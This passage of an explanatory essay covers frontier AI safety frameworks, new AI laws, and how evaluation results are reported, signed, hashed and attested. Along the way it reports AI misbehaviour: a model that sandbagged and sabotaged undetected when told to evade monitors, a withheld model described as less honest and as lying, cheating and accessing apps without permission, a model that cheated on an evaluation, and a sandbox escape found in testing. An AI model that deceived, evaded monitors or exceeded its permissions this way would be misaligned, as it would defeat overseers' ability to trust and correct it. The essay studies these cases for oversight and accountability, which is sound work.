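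The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gives the change qualified support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. But it is concerned that the new system relies on Anthropic to report on itself, and that other companies may use the change as a reason to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023.

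GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep has little value. But if the commitments were always revisable, many people relied on the old policy for an assurance it did not give. The same could be true of any other developer's framework, even one that sounds firm.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers severe risks from the most capable models. It uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose such a risk without further protection. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, summarises the framework in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. According to that summary, an internal governance body must review and approve a documented safety case, which is an argument rather than a particular score, before Google DeepMind can deploy such a model broadly.

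Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* commits the company to involving outsiders "where required or appropriate". Unless a law requires their involvement, the company decides when it is appropriate.

Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024 and says it will keep developing the framework as it identifies new risks. The latest, version 3.1, came out on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version, considers it an improvement overall, partly because it adds a lower set of capability levels for the company to track. But the analysis calls the new section on governance thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. It also notes that this was the only version the company published without a press release. People who rely on a framework therefore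 need to check for new versions themselves.

### GPT‑6 Astra: released at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At this level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text of the framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High standard, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

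Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the requirement more mildly, as a duty to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. That is closer to what OpenAI did. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would change the framework to bring its new safeguards together.

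OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the firm finding, OpenAI had already put stronger safeguards in place. If it began when OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger, OpenAI should have stopped work on Astra until it had specified the standard. In that case, the smaller-scale work is hard to reconcile with "halt". OpenAI may have specified a Critical standard internally, since the framework does not require it to publish one. But neither *Path to Astra* nor the launch-day summary includes one, so the public can't check the safeguards against it.

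OpenAI explained in some detail why it considered Astra dangerous. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

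The evidence that the safeguards were good enough is harder to assess. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and other protections are meant to catch what the model doesn't refuse. But OpenAI's post gives no threshold for this safeguard, although its framework calls for one. Readers therefore can't tell whether 91.5% comfortably exceeded the threshold or fell short and led to a compromise. The post also doesn't name the person who made the decision.

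At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with extra monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this monitoring may mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A business that builds on Astra can therefore have legitimate tasks stopped under a criterion it had no say in.

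OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch discloses that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI said that it had instructed the model to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer rules than Sol. It released the model and said it would keep investigating.

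### GPT‑6.1 Astra: withheld

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI called off the October launch of the next version, GPT‑6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than GPT‑6 Astra, was better at long tasks without human help, and was less inclined to give up or do only part of a task. But it was also less honest and less inclined to ask permission.

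OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer's own criteria can stop a release, because the company gave up something of value. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* notes that the cancellation came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has often presented new products. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people had expected a major improvement over the previous model.

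Outside pressure may have made the decision easier. That week a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on AI agents that had gone out of control, and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. A model that misled its users would have been especially awkward to release then. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered.

The public learned even less about the criteria than it had with GPT‑6 Astra. Press accounts of the interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, include no scores, no limit and nothing about whether the Safety Advisory Group was involved. Jain did say that a model that respects every boundary may stop working as soon as a task gets hard. OpenAI must therefore have some view of how much usefulness to give up for caution, but it has not published one.

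OpenAI can't be requiring a new model to be at least as safe as the old one on every measure, because it released GPT‑6 Astra even though that model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Some regressions block a release and others lead to more research. There may be good reasons to treat these two differently, since users would have encountered GPT‑6.1's dishonesty in ordinary work, whereas GPT‑6 Astra mostly evaded monitors when testers told it to. But outsiders have to guess OpenAI's rule from only two cases.

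OpenAI gave no new release date for GPT‑6.1 Astra and hoped to reuse its base model for later models. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested a GPT‑6.2 Astra, so OpenAI kept developing the line. Shelving a version pauses releases for an unknown length of time, and the criteria OpenAI applies to the successor matter next.

### What the law fixes

Laws have begun to make these voluntary frameworks mandatory. GovAI notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for the main laws in Europe, California and New York. As a result, those laws mostly require developers to set their own criteria and follow them.

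The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of the three. It applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has no stake in the release, and it can overrule the provider's chief executive by requiring the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

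The EU's AI Act sets no pass marks. A provider can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. A signatory writes its own safety framework, defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. It must justify those choices to the EU's AI Office, and it may proceed only if the model meets the framework's criteria. The Office can question a limit it considers too loose.

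California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and decide whether to deploy a model. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This is a far lower bar than the one OpenAI uses, which is thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers still choose the thresholds at which they consider a model risky.

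Under SB 53, a developer can change its own framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own rule, but a company that openly rewrites the rule first may be acting legally. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document because the law's definition of catastrophic risk differs from the company's own. Readers may therefore have to look beyond a company's best-known policy to find out which of its promises are legally binding.

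New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a release criterion, though a vague one, and would have left the attorney general and the courts to decide what was unreasonable. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law drops the ban and largely follows California's approach. It gives developers only 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

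None of these laws would have determined in advance whether either Astra release went ahead, but they might make it easier to find out afterwards whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

### Should a developer set its own pass mark?

The best argument for leaving the criteria to developers is that nobody else can keep them up to date. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench made the test useless for measuring the next model, and OpenAI replaced it with newer material far faster than a parliament could have replaced a score written into law. In 2024, Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer fixing its tests in advance. It said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that old tests could miss new dangers.

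Some limits also lack a clear meaning because the science is still too immature. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. An outside body would have faced the same uncertainty with less knowledge of the model. Karnofsky's case for revisable commitments is persuasive here, because a company held to a rule it now believes is mistaken will spend its effort on the wrong protections.

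The opposing argument is that an interest in the outcome does the most damage when the judgement is subjective. It matters less who reads the result if a test gives a clear answer, but when the answer is uncertain, a company with billions of dollars at stake can reach the convenient conclusion in good faith. The shop's manager did something similar when she set a strict limit on the mistakes that cost her money and none on the ones that cost her customers.

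Revisions can drift in the same direction. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the short interval had led to rushed, poorer tests. This may well be true, and the three-day delay probably did no harm, but the explanation is harder to trust because the company that missed the deadline also changed it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapse, which was visible only because the old rule was so specific. Fewer lapses will be identifiable under a policy that asks for "strong arguments".

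Developers partly accept this objection. Anthropic says in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is adequate. OpenAI has asked for common standards. So the practical disagreement is mostly about what to do until a competent outside body exists and how much a company should sacrifice if its rivals don't follow.

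Knowledge of the system matters most for writing the tests and interpreting the results. It matters much less for deciding how many deaths, thefts or wrongly refused refunds are tolerable, since the people who would be harmed are mostly outside the company. A developer can reasonably write the tests and propose the limits, but someone who doesn't profit from the release should approve the limits and any exceptions. Anthropic's board and Trust come closer to this than OpenAI's advisory group, whose members can be removed at any time by the executives they advise. But Anthropic's directors have a duty to a company that earns money from its models, and the Trust's approval is necessary only in particular cases.

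Rules also need to be harder to loosen than to tighten. Neither company's framework prevents it from relaxing a threshold while it is testing a model that might cross that threshold. A short waiting period before a looser rule takes effect would let a developer correct a mistaken rule, but not in time to clear the model that had just failed it.

The shop can easily adopt both ideas. The manager still proposes the limits, but the head of support must agree to them and can block a release. The owner may overrule either of them in writing, giving a reason that goes into the release record. A stricter limit can apply at once, but a looser one applies only from the next candidate onwards. The head of support first asks for a limit on wrongful refusals. Nobody knows yet what a reasonable figure would be, so for the first two weeks of the trial an employee checks every refund request the new agent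 turns down. The trial covers only 5% of customers, so there are few refusals to check.

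## Writing and signing the report

Before the limited trial starts on 20 March, the payment company asks the shop for evidence that the new refund agent is safe to connect to real accounts. The manager wrote the eight-line release record for people who had followed the tests. If she sent it, the payment company would learn that the agent made two unauthorised refunds in 773 requests, but not who decided which refunds were unauthorised, where the requests came from, or whether the shop had left any requests out.

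### What a reader needs

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to state at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The shop's report might cover them like this.

| Part | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On ordinary refund requests, agent 4.2 makes unauthorised refunds less than 1% of the time. The payment company will use this to decide whether to allow a trial with 5% of customers. |
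| Tasks | 773 random requests from February, all in English, which the engineers had not seen before the test |
| Configuration | The supplier's model of 3 March, instructions v17, the code version and every setting |
| Budget | 20 steps per conversation, one run per request |
| Scoring | Two employees separately compared each refund with the policy. They disagreed on five, and the head of support decided those. |
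| Results | Two unauthorised refunds (0.26%); with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 0.8%. In a separate test of past failures, one double refund in 125 runs. A file gives the outcome of every run. |
| Validity checks | An engineer confirmed that the order notes contain no employees' decisions. Two people read 60 random passes. |
| Exclusions | None. The payment system crashed during six requests, which the engineers ran again. The first transcripts are attached. |
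| Limits | No deliberate fraud, no sale periods, and no separate count of wrongly refused refunds |
| Interests | The shop wrote, ran and scored the test, and saves staff time if the trial goes ahead. |

The 0.8% matters because an agent whose true failure rate is somewhat higher than 0.26% could also fail only twice in 773 requests. An agent that made unauthorised refunds on 0.8% of requests would have two or fewer failures in only about 5% of such tests.

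Dates and places can matter as much as settings. ISED gives the example of asking who Canada's current prime minister is, because the question is specific to one country and its answer changes. The shop would have the same problem if it changed its policy on damaged goods on 1 March, because the correct outcome for a February request would depend on which policy the employees applied.

ISED asks for the scoring formula or code. Evaluators should give the model version and prompt if a language model did the grading, or the graders' written instructions if people did. They should also say how much of the automatic grading was checked by hand.

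A report should have a separate line for exclusions, even if only to say there were none. A reader who saw only one of METR's three estimates for GPT‑5.6 Sol, without the rule for counting the runs in which the model cheated, would have had no reason to suspect that the other two existed.

### What published results leave out

Few published results come with this much information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered 101,843 results (101,955 elsewhere in the paper) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked which details accompanied each one. They started with the few details needed to rerun a test: the temperature and maximum answer length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For agents, the plan and the limits were missing every time. Those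 limits would include a step limit, and the shop and the payment company got different scores because the shop had not written down its step limit.

Across 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers supplied 0.0% of the basic details on average, compared with 16.6% for outside evaluators.

These figures describe a database, so the original documents may report somewhat more. Results reach the database through software converters, copies of leaderboards and volunteers' contributions. A temperature that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card may therefore count as missing. When a detail is missing in every case, the researchers' data collection may be partly responsible. They also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. That figure calls for the same caution, because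 many of the details come from descriptive cards, and they had matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks with one. Still, a customer who compares models on leaderboards will often see no more than the database holds.

Also, 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a test of 30 problems a difference of two answers exceeds it. Without the settings, nobody can tell which of the 94 discrepancies come from chance and which from differences in the test.

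### System cards and structured records

A system card is a long prose document, so its writers can explain unusual choices. For example, Anthropic was able to say that it ran its simulated influence operation on a model variant with reduced safety training, which a form might have had no box for. But a reader who wants the token limit has to search for it, and may not notice if it's missing.

A structured record has a named field for each detail, so anyone can see when a detail is missing, and a program can compare thousands of records. Reuel and colleagues also use structure to specify what a score refers to. They trace the claim that GPT‑5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH‑500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Somebody else's "MATH score" could easily refer to different problems.

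A report on an agent needs more fields than a report on a model, because readers need to know what the agent did as well as what it answered. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose a common format in which agents built with different toolkits would output their reply, their tool calls and some notes for the evaluator. The paper describes the format as work in progress.

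Filling in every field doesn't make a test any good. Reuel and colleagues check whether a detail is present and leave the reader to judge its quality, and they deliberately give no grades. The shop should write two or three pages of prose for the payment company's managers and a structured file for its engineers.

### Results for every case

The outcome of each request is the most useful part of that file. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for releasing this kind of data, using OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 test items.

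One of its examples is a set of about 1,000 puzzles from the benchmark bAbI, intended to test simple deduction. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the puzzles by which models tended to get them right. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" landed in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" landed in another. If the puzzles measured only deduction, the groups should have had little to do with the animal in the answer. So models differed partly in which animals they tended to name, perhaps because one would expect a sheep to fear wolves, and the total score does not show this difference.

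The researchers also calculated how well each question separates strong models from weak ones, using the correlation between success on that question and the score on all the others. The correlation was 0.84 for one MMLU question but near zero or negative for two others. Some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on those two, which may have wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording. The shop couldn't do this calculation with only two agents, which is a good reason for evaluators to pool their data.

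OpenEval stores the original question separately from the full input that the model received. This would have helped the shop, whose software added order notes and employees' decisions to the input. A reader who saw only the customers' messages would never have found those decisions.

The obvious objection to sharing the responses is the extra work. The researchers reply that the responses already exist once a test is over, so nobody has to pay to run the model again, and the extra work is converting, checking and uploading them. That seems right for a single evaluation. A shared archive takes more work, as the researchers acknowledge, because somebody has to coordinate contributors and maintain the storage for years.

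### What has to stay confidential

The other objection is that published questions end up in training data, and the advice on this conflicts. The OpenEval researchers would still publish by default, with safeguards such as holding back some questions, giving access only to verified people, or releasing after a fixed delay. ISED also defaults to openness, but argues that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce contamination substantially, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training material.

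Evaluators can partly meet both concerns by publishing the outcome for each case without the case itself. The shop could list a case number, a category such as "gift card" and whether each agent passed. A reader could then recalculate the paired comparison and see which categories got worse, but couldn't judge whether a case was fair.

Contamination isn't the only reason to withhold something. ISED lists dangerous content, such as questions about making weapons, and methods of attack that would work as instructions for criminals. When evaluators withhold a dataset, it asks them to describe how they made and checked it, and if possible to give invented examples. It also suggests three levels of disclosure, which for the shop could work as follows:

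- **The public** gets the ten-part summary. The summary says that the agent sometimes pays twice, but not what to type to make it happen.
- **The payment company** gets every transcript with customers' names and addresses removed, including the transcript of the double refund.
- **The supplier of the model** gets the conversations in which the model failed, if the shop is satisfied that it won't train on them.

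An outside evaluator may also need the developer's permission before it publishes anything, depending on its contract.

### Three kinds of signature

Once the report is written, somebody signs it, and people use the word "signed" for three quite different things.

When the manager puts her name on the report, she accepts responsibility for it. The payment company can ask her questions, and if she lied, she may lose her job or face a lawsuit. But the company can't tell from her name whether somebody edited the file after she sent it.

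A cryptographic signature deals with that. The shop has two matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Software uses the private key to sign a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits. The signature no longer fits if even one character of the file has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the shop's private key signed this exact file. It doesn't show which employee signed it or whether anyone read the report first, and anyone who steals the key can sign too.

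A hardware attestation comes from a chip. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. As the program loads, the chip records exactly which software it is and signs that record with a key that the manufacturer built in. A well-designed test program can add the identity of the model, the test data and the result to the attestation. This gives the reader evidence of what ran, but it doesn't show whether the test was sensible.

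A report can have any of the three without the others. If the payment company suspects the manager was careless, it wants a person to answer for the report. If it worries that someone altered the file in transit, it wants the cryptographic signature. If it suspects that the shop tested a different agent, only the attestation helps.

### The refund report from hashing to checking

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. SHA‑256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, whether the file is one line or a million transcripts. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash. A hash reveals almost nothing about a large file, so the shop can publish the hash of its test requests without publishing the requests.

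The shop can protect its report in five steps.

| Step | What the shop or the payment company does | What this would detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hash the plan | On 9 March, the shop hashes the criteria and the 773 requests and puts the hashes in a public log | A limit that someone loosened, or hard requests that someone swapped, after seeing the score |
| 2. Hash the results | After the test, it hashes the configuration, transcripts, scores and report, and lists all the hashes in one file | Any later change to any of these files, once the list is signed |
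| 3. Sign the list | It signs that file with its private key | A forged report in the shop's name, or a changed list |
| 4. Log the list | It enters the signed list in a dated log to which people can only add, and which somebody else maintains | A backdated report, or a bad report that the shop quietly replaced with a better one |
| 5. Check | The payment company recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and dates, and counts the failures in the transcripts again | All of the above, and mistakes in the arithmetic |

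Suppose a colleague in sales thinks the double refund looks bad and changes "one" to "none" before forwarding the report. The payment company's engineer recalculates the hash, finds that it doesn't match the one on the signed list, and asks for the original. If she doesn't recalculate it, even a good signature won't reveal the change.

The log in the first step needs to be outside the shop's control. If the shop keeps it on its own server, the manager could replace the whole log, dates included.

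If the shop has cleaned its data, it should hash the files from before and after the cleaning. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) recommends this for agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency removes hidden text from each application in case the text contains instructions to the model, so an auditor must be able to check that the agency removed nothing else. The shop had a good reason to delete the employees' decisions from the order notes, but a suspicious reader should be able to compare the two files and see that it deleted nothing more.

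These steps can't show that the test took place. If the engineers accidentally ran the agent with instructions v18, the v17 file would still be genuine, with a matching hash and a valid signature, even though the agent never used it. A dishonest team could also invent all 773 transcripts and sign them. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) finds the same gap in two widely used security tools, in‑toto and Sigstore. They can link software to the process that built it, but they don't link a number in a report to the computation that produced it.

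A hardware attestation can narrow this gap. In the check Bicakci describes, the auditor first sends a random number that the chip must include in its answer, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The auditor then checks that the chip's signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the recorded software matches a list of approved versions the agency published beforehand. Bicakci notes a conflict of interest if the agency keeps that list, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. In the shop's case, the payment company could keep the list, and an attestation that showed v18 would fail the check.

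An attested result doesn't have to be repeatable. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small experiment that combined the hash of an agent's outcome with a fresh random number in a signed statement about the machine. The experiment used a software imitation of the security chip, so it shows only that the procedure works, not how well real hardware resists attack. The signed statement ties the machine to the outcome that occurred, and it remains valid even if the model would answer differently next time. A reader who wants to know whether the agent would do as well again still needs more runs.

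A signature doesn't make a bad test good. The new agent scored 82% when the order notes contained the employees' decisions. The shop could have hashed, signed, logged and attested that score, and every check would have succeeded.

A signature also doesn't reveal omitted results. If the shop runs its test four times and signs only the fourth report, the payment company still receives a valid document. The shop can reduce this problem by logging each attempt before it begins, so that an attempt without a result stands out, but the payment company still can't detect a run that nobody logged.

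### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version of an attested test so that a developer and an auditor could work together when neither trusts the other. The developer doesn't want to reveal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone could copy them. The auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, because the developer could train on them. The method has three steps.

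1. **Prepare.** An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a new pair of keys. The chip attests to both, so the developer can check that it is dealing with a genuine enclave running the expected software. The developer encrypts the model so that only the enclave can open it. The enclave shrinks the model by storing its weights less precisely, hashes the original and the smaller version, and publishes an attestation that one came from the other. A model that fits as it is can skip this step.
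2. **Audit.** The developer sends the model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the test program and the questions, all encrypted. The enclave hashes everything, runs the test, and releases a single overall score. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.
3. **Use.** When a customer later sends a request, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log and refuses to run if it doesn't. The customer receives an answer and evidence that it came from the audited model.

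The third step guards against a company testing one model and selling another, which an ordinary report can't do. It can also catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

The researchers tried the audit on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no access to a graphics chip (GPU), so the model ran on an ordinary processor (CPU).

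| | Enclave on a CPU | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | Ordinary GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 times in their text, but that figure matches the CPU without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave roughly doubled the cost of using a CPU, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. The difference in time is even larger. A test that generates a million tokens would take about six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

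The accuracy figures show a weakness in the first step. The model running on the GPU at higher precision scored 7.5 points more than the smaller version in the enclave. Chance would not easily explain a gap that large on 500 questions. The researchers attribute it to the smaller version's lower precision and shorter limit on input text. An attestation that the smaller model came from the larger one therefore does not guarantee that they behave alike, and a customer who uses the full model would be relying on the smaller model's score.

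Releasing only one score keeps the auditor's questions from leaking, but it also withholds the case-by-case results that help people spot a faulty test. An auditor could release more, at some risk of leaking the questions.

Everyone also has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, in this case Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The researchers suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so each reader can rely on a maker they trust. But then the model and the questions are in several enclaves, and a flaw in any enclave could leak both.

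### The double-blind test of a Google model

Google and several partners have since used a GPU enclave to test a company's private model. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller models, with unpublished prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). MLCommons, an industry consortium, owns the benchmark, and AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside evaluation of AI, handled the prompts and judged the answers. OpenMined supplied the software that managed the exchange. Singapore AISI took part in a second test with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. An earlier trial in 2024 used GPT‑2, a very old model, and five rows of test data.

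Normally an outsider who tests a private model has to send prompts to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them, and the only protection is a promise not to keep them. Developers will rarely hand over their weights instead. The double-blind arrangement was meant to protect AVERI's and MLCommons' prompts from Google, and Google's weights and code from AVERI. Each side was to check the enclave's attestation, upload its material in encrypted form, and approve the other's code before anything ran. AVERI's staff then decrypted and judged the answers, so unlike the auditor in the 2025 prototype, they could look at individual cases. The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had seen, and MLCommons can use them again if the protection held.

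Secret code is awkward to approve, so the partners have each side black out the secret parts and let software check that those parts only call functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This didn't fully work for Gemini, because Google's own code does some of the model's calculations and replacing it with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering for this project. As a result, some of the code that went into the enclave was code nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the list. The partners told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

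Google also had a large part in the verification, since the enclave ran in its cloud and its services signed and checked the attestation report. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version that ran, because that requires private keys. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. That assumption is reasonable when the cloud company has no interest in the test, but Google also owned the model being tested, so AVERI was relying partly on Google to protect prompts that Google wasn't supposed to see.

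The test was still better than a promise, because the partners were worried about accidental leaks into training data as well as deliberate ones, and an enclave makes accidental leaks much less likely. Trask and colleagues disclose the test's weaknesses themselves. A stronger test would put the model in another company's cloud, or at least let an independent service check the attestation.

They published no scores, so readers learn nothing about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is, but the test is evidence that organisations can run a private benchmark on a private model this way. A large share of the paper's authors work for Google and most of the rest come from the partner organisations, so no outsider has yet assessed the arrangement.

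The cost looks much lower than it did in 2025, though the evidence is thin. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, a figure they take from engineers at Nvidia, which makes the chip. Schnabl and colleagues had guessed that a GPU enclave would cost about five times as much as ordinary computing. In the new test, the legal agreements and the parties' review of each other's code took the longest. The model also fitted on a single GPU, whereas larger models will need many enclaves working together.

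### How far practice has come

Ordinary customers can't yet buy an attested test of this kind from the largest suppliers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from September, reviewed the evaluation services of Amazon (Bedrock), OpenAI (Evals) and Google (Vertex AI), using the companies' documentation from 22 May. All three give customers a report of the results, but none signs it cryptographically. OpenAI planned to shut its service down on 30 November.

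Ansari found that Anthropic and Google cryptographically sign parts of a model's reasoning so that their systems can detect whether a customer has altered those parts before sending them back. Signing a file of test results would be no harder, but proving that a particular model produced the results is. Ansari places such proof among mechanisms that need roughly five to ten years of further research, though the double-blind test suggests that this estimate could be pessimistic for small models and willing partners. A purely mathematical proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but it is still far too slow for large models.

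Ansari also found that Google and Amazon rent out enclaves but don't offer them through the services most customers use to reach a model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't document any use of enclaves to run models for customers.

The shop can start without waiting for any of them. Its engineers can hash the files, sign the list and enter it in an outside log with free tools. They can't hash the model, because the supplier doesn't give the shop the weights. In the report they can give only the version name the supplier's service returned, and the payment company has to trust the supplier that the name is right.

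## Why outsiders are asked to trust internal tests, and what they can check

The payment company now has the shop's report, the outcome of every request and the transcripts with customers' names removed. The hashes match, so nobody has altered the files since the shop signed them. But the payment company still has to take several things on trust, starting with the verdicts of the two shop employees who decided which refunds were unauthorised.

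The payment company can check those verdicts by reading a random sample of the transcripts. The shop counted two unauthorised refunds in 773 requests. Suppose its employees were too lenient and missed ten more, so the agent exceeded its limit of three and should have failed. Someone who reads 100 of the other 771 transcripts has about a 75% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. With 200 transcripts, the chance is about 95%. If the employees missed only two, the agent should still have failed, but a reader of 200 transcripts would have only about a 45% chance of seeing at least one of them.

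Reading more transcripts won't show whether customers will get the same agent, or how it handles tricks that nobody at the shop tried. So the payment company asks to run its own tests on the agent. The manager hesitates because a leaked trick would help fraudsters, the payment company also serves competing shops that would like to see the agent's instructions, and few outsiders understand the refund policy. The agent isn't public yet, and the trial starts in a few days.

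Developers of the most advanced models have much the same reasons for keeping evidence to themselves. The evidence may contain dangerous details or trade secrets, few people have the expertise to assess it, the systems may be unreleased, and developers want to move quickly.

### Whom the secrecy should keep out

A reason that justifies keeping something from the public may not justify keeping it from a vetted evaluator, an outsider whom the developer has checked and who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

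Some evidence, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, is too dangerous to publish, but companies may still be able to show it to a vetted evaluator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already share sensitive information, under carefully controlled terms, with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people they hire to break into their systems).

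Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a fact that matters for judging risk can also interest a competitor. A person familiar with the AI companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). The companies also fear that evaluators who work in their offices could take secrets to rivals. METR, which is often the evaluator, considers it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for confidential details before publication. So trade secrets can justify a developer withholding particular items, in some cases even from the evaluator, but not hiding that it has done so.

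Brundage and colleagues accept that much of the evidence takes an expert to interpret. A member of the public could easily misjudge what a model's raw reasoning meant. This is a reason to have experts read the evidence, whoever employs them. A shortage of experts doesn't justify keeping the evidence secret from anyone, though it may make it hard for a company to get a good outside review.

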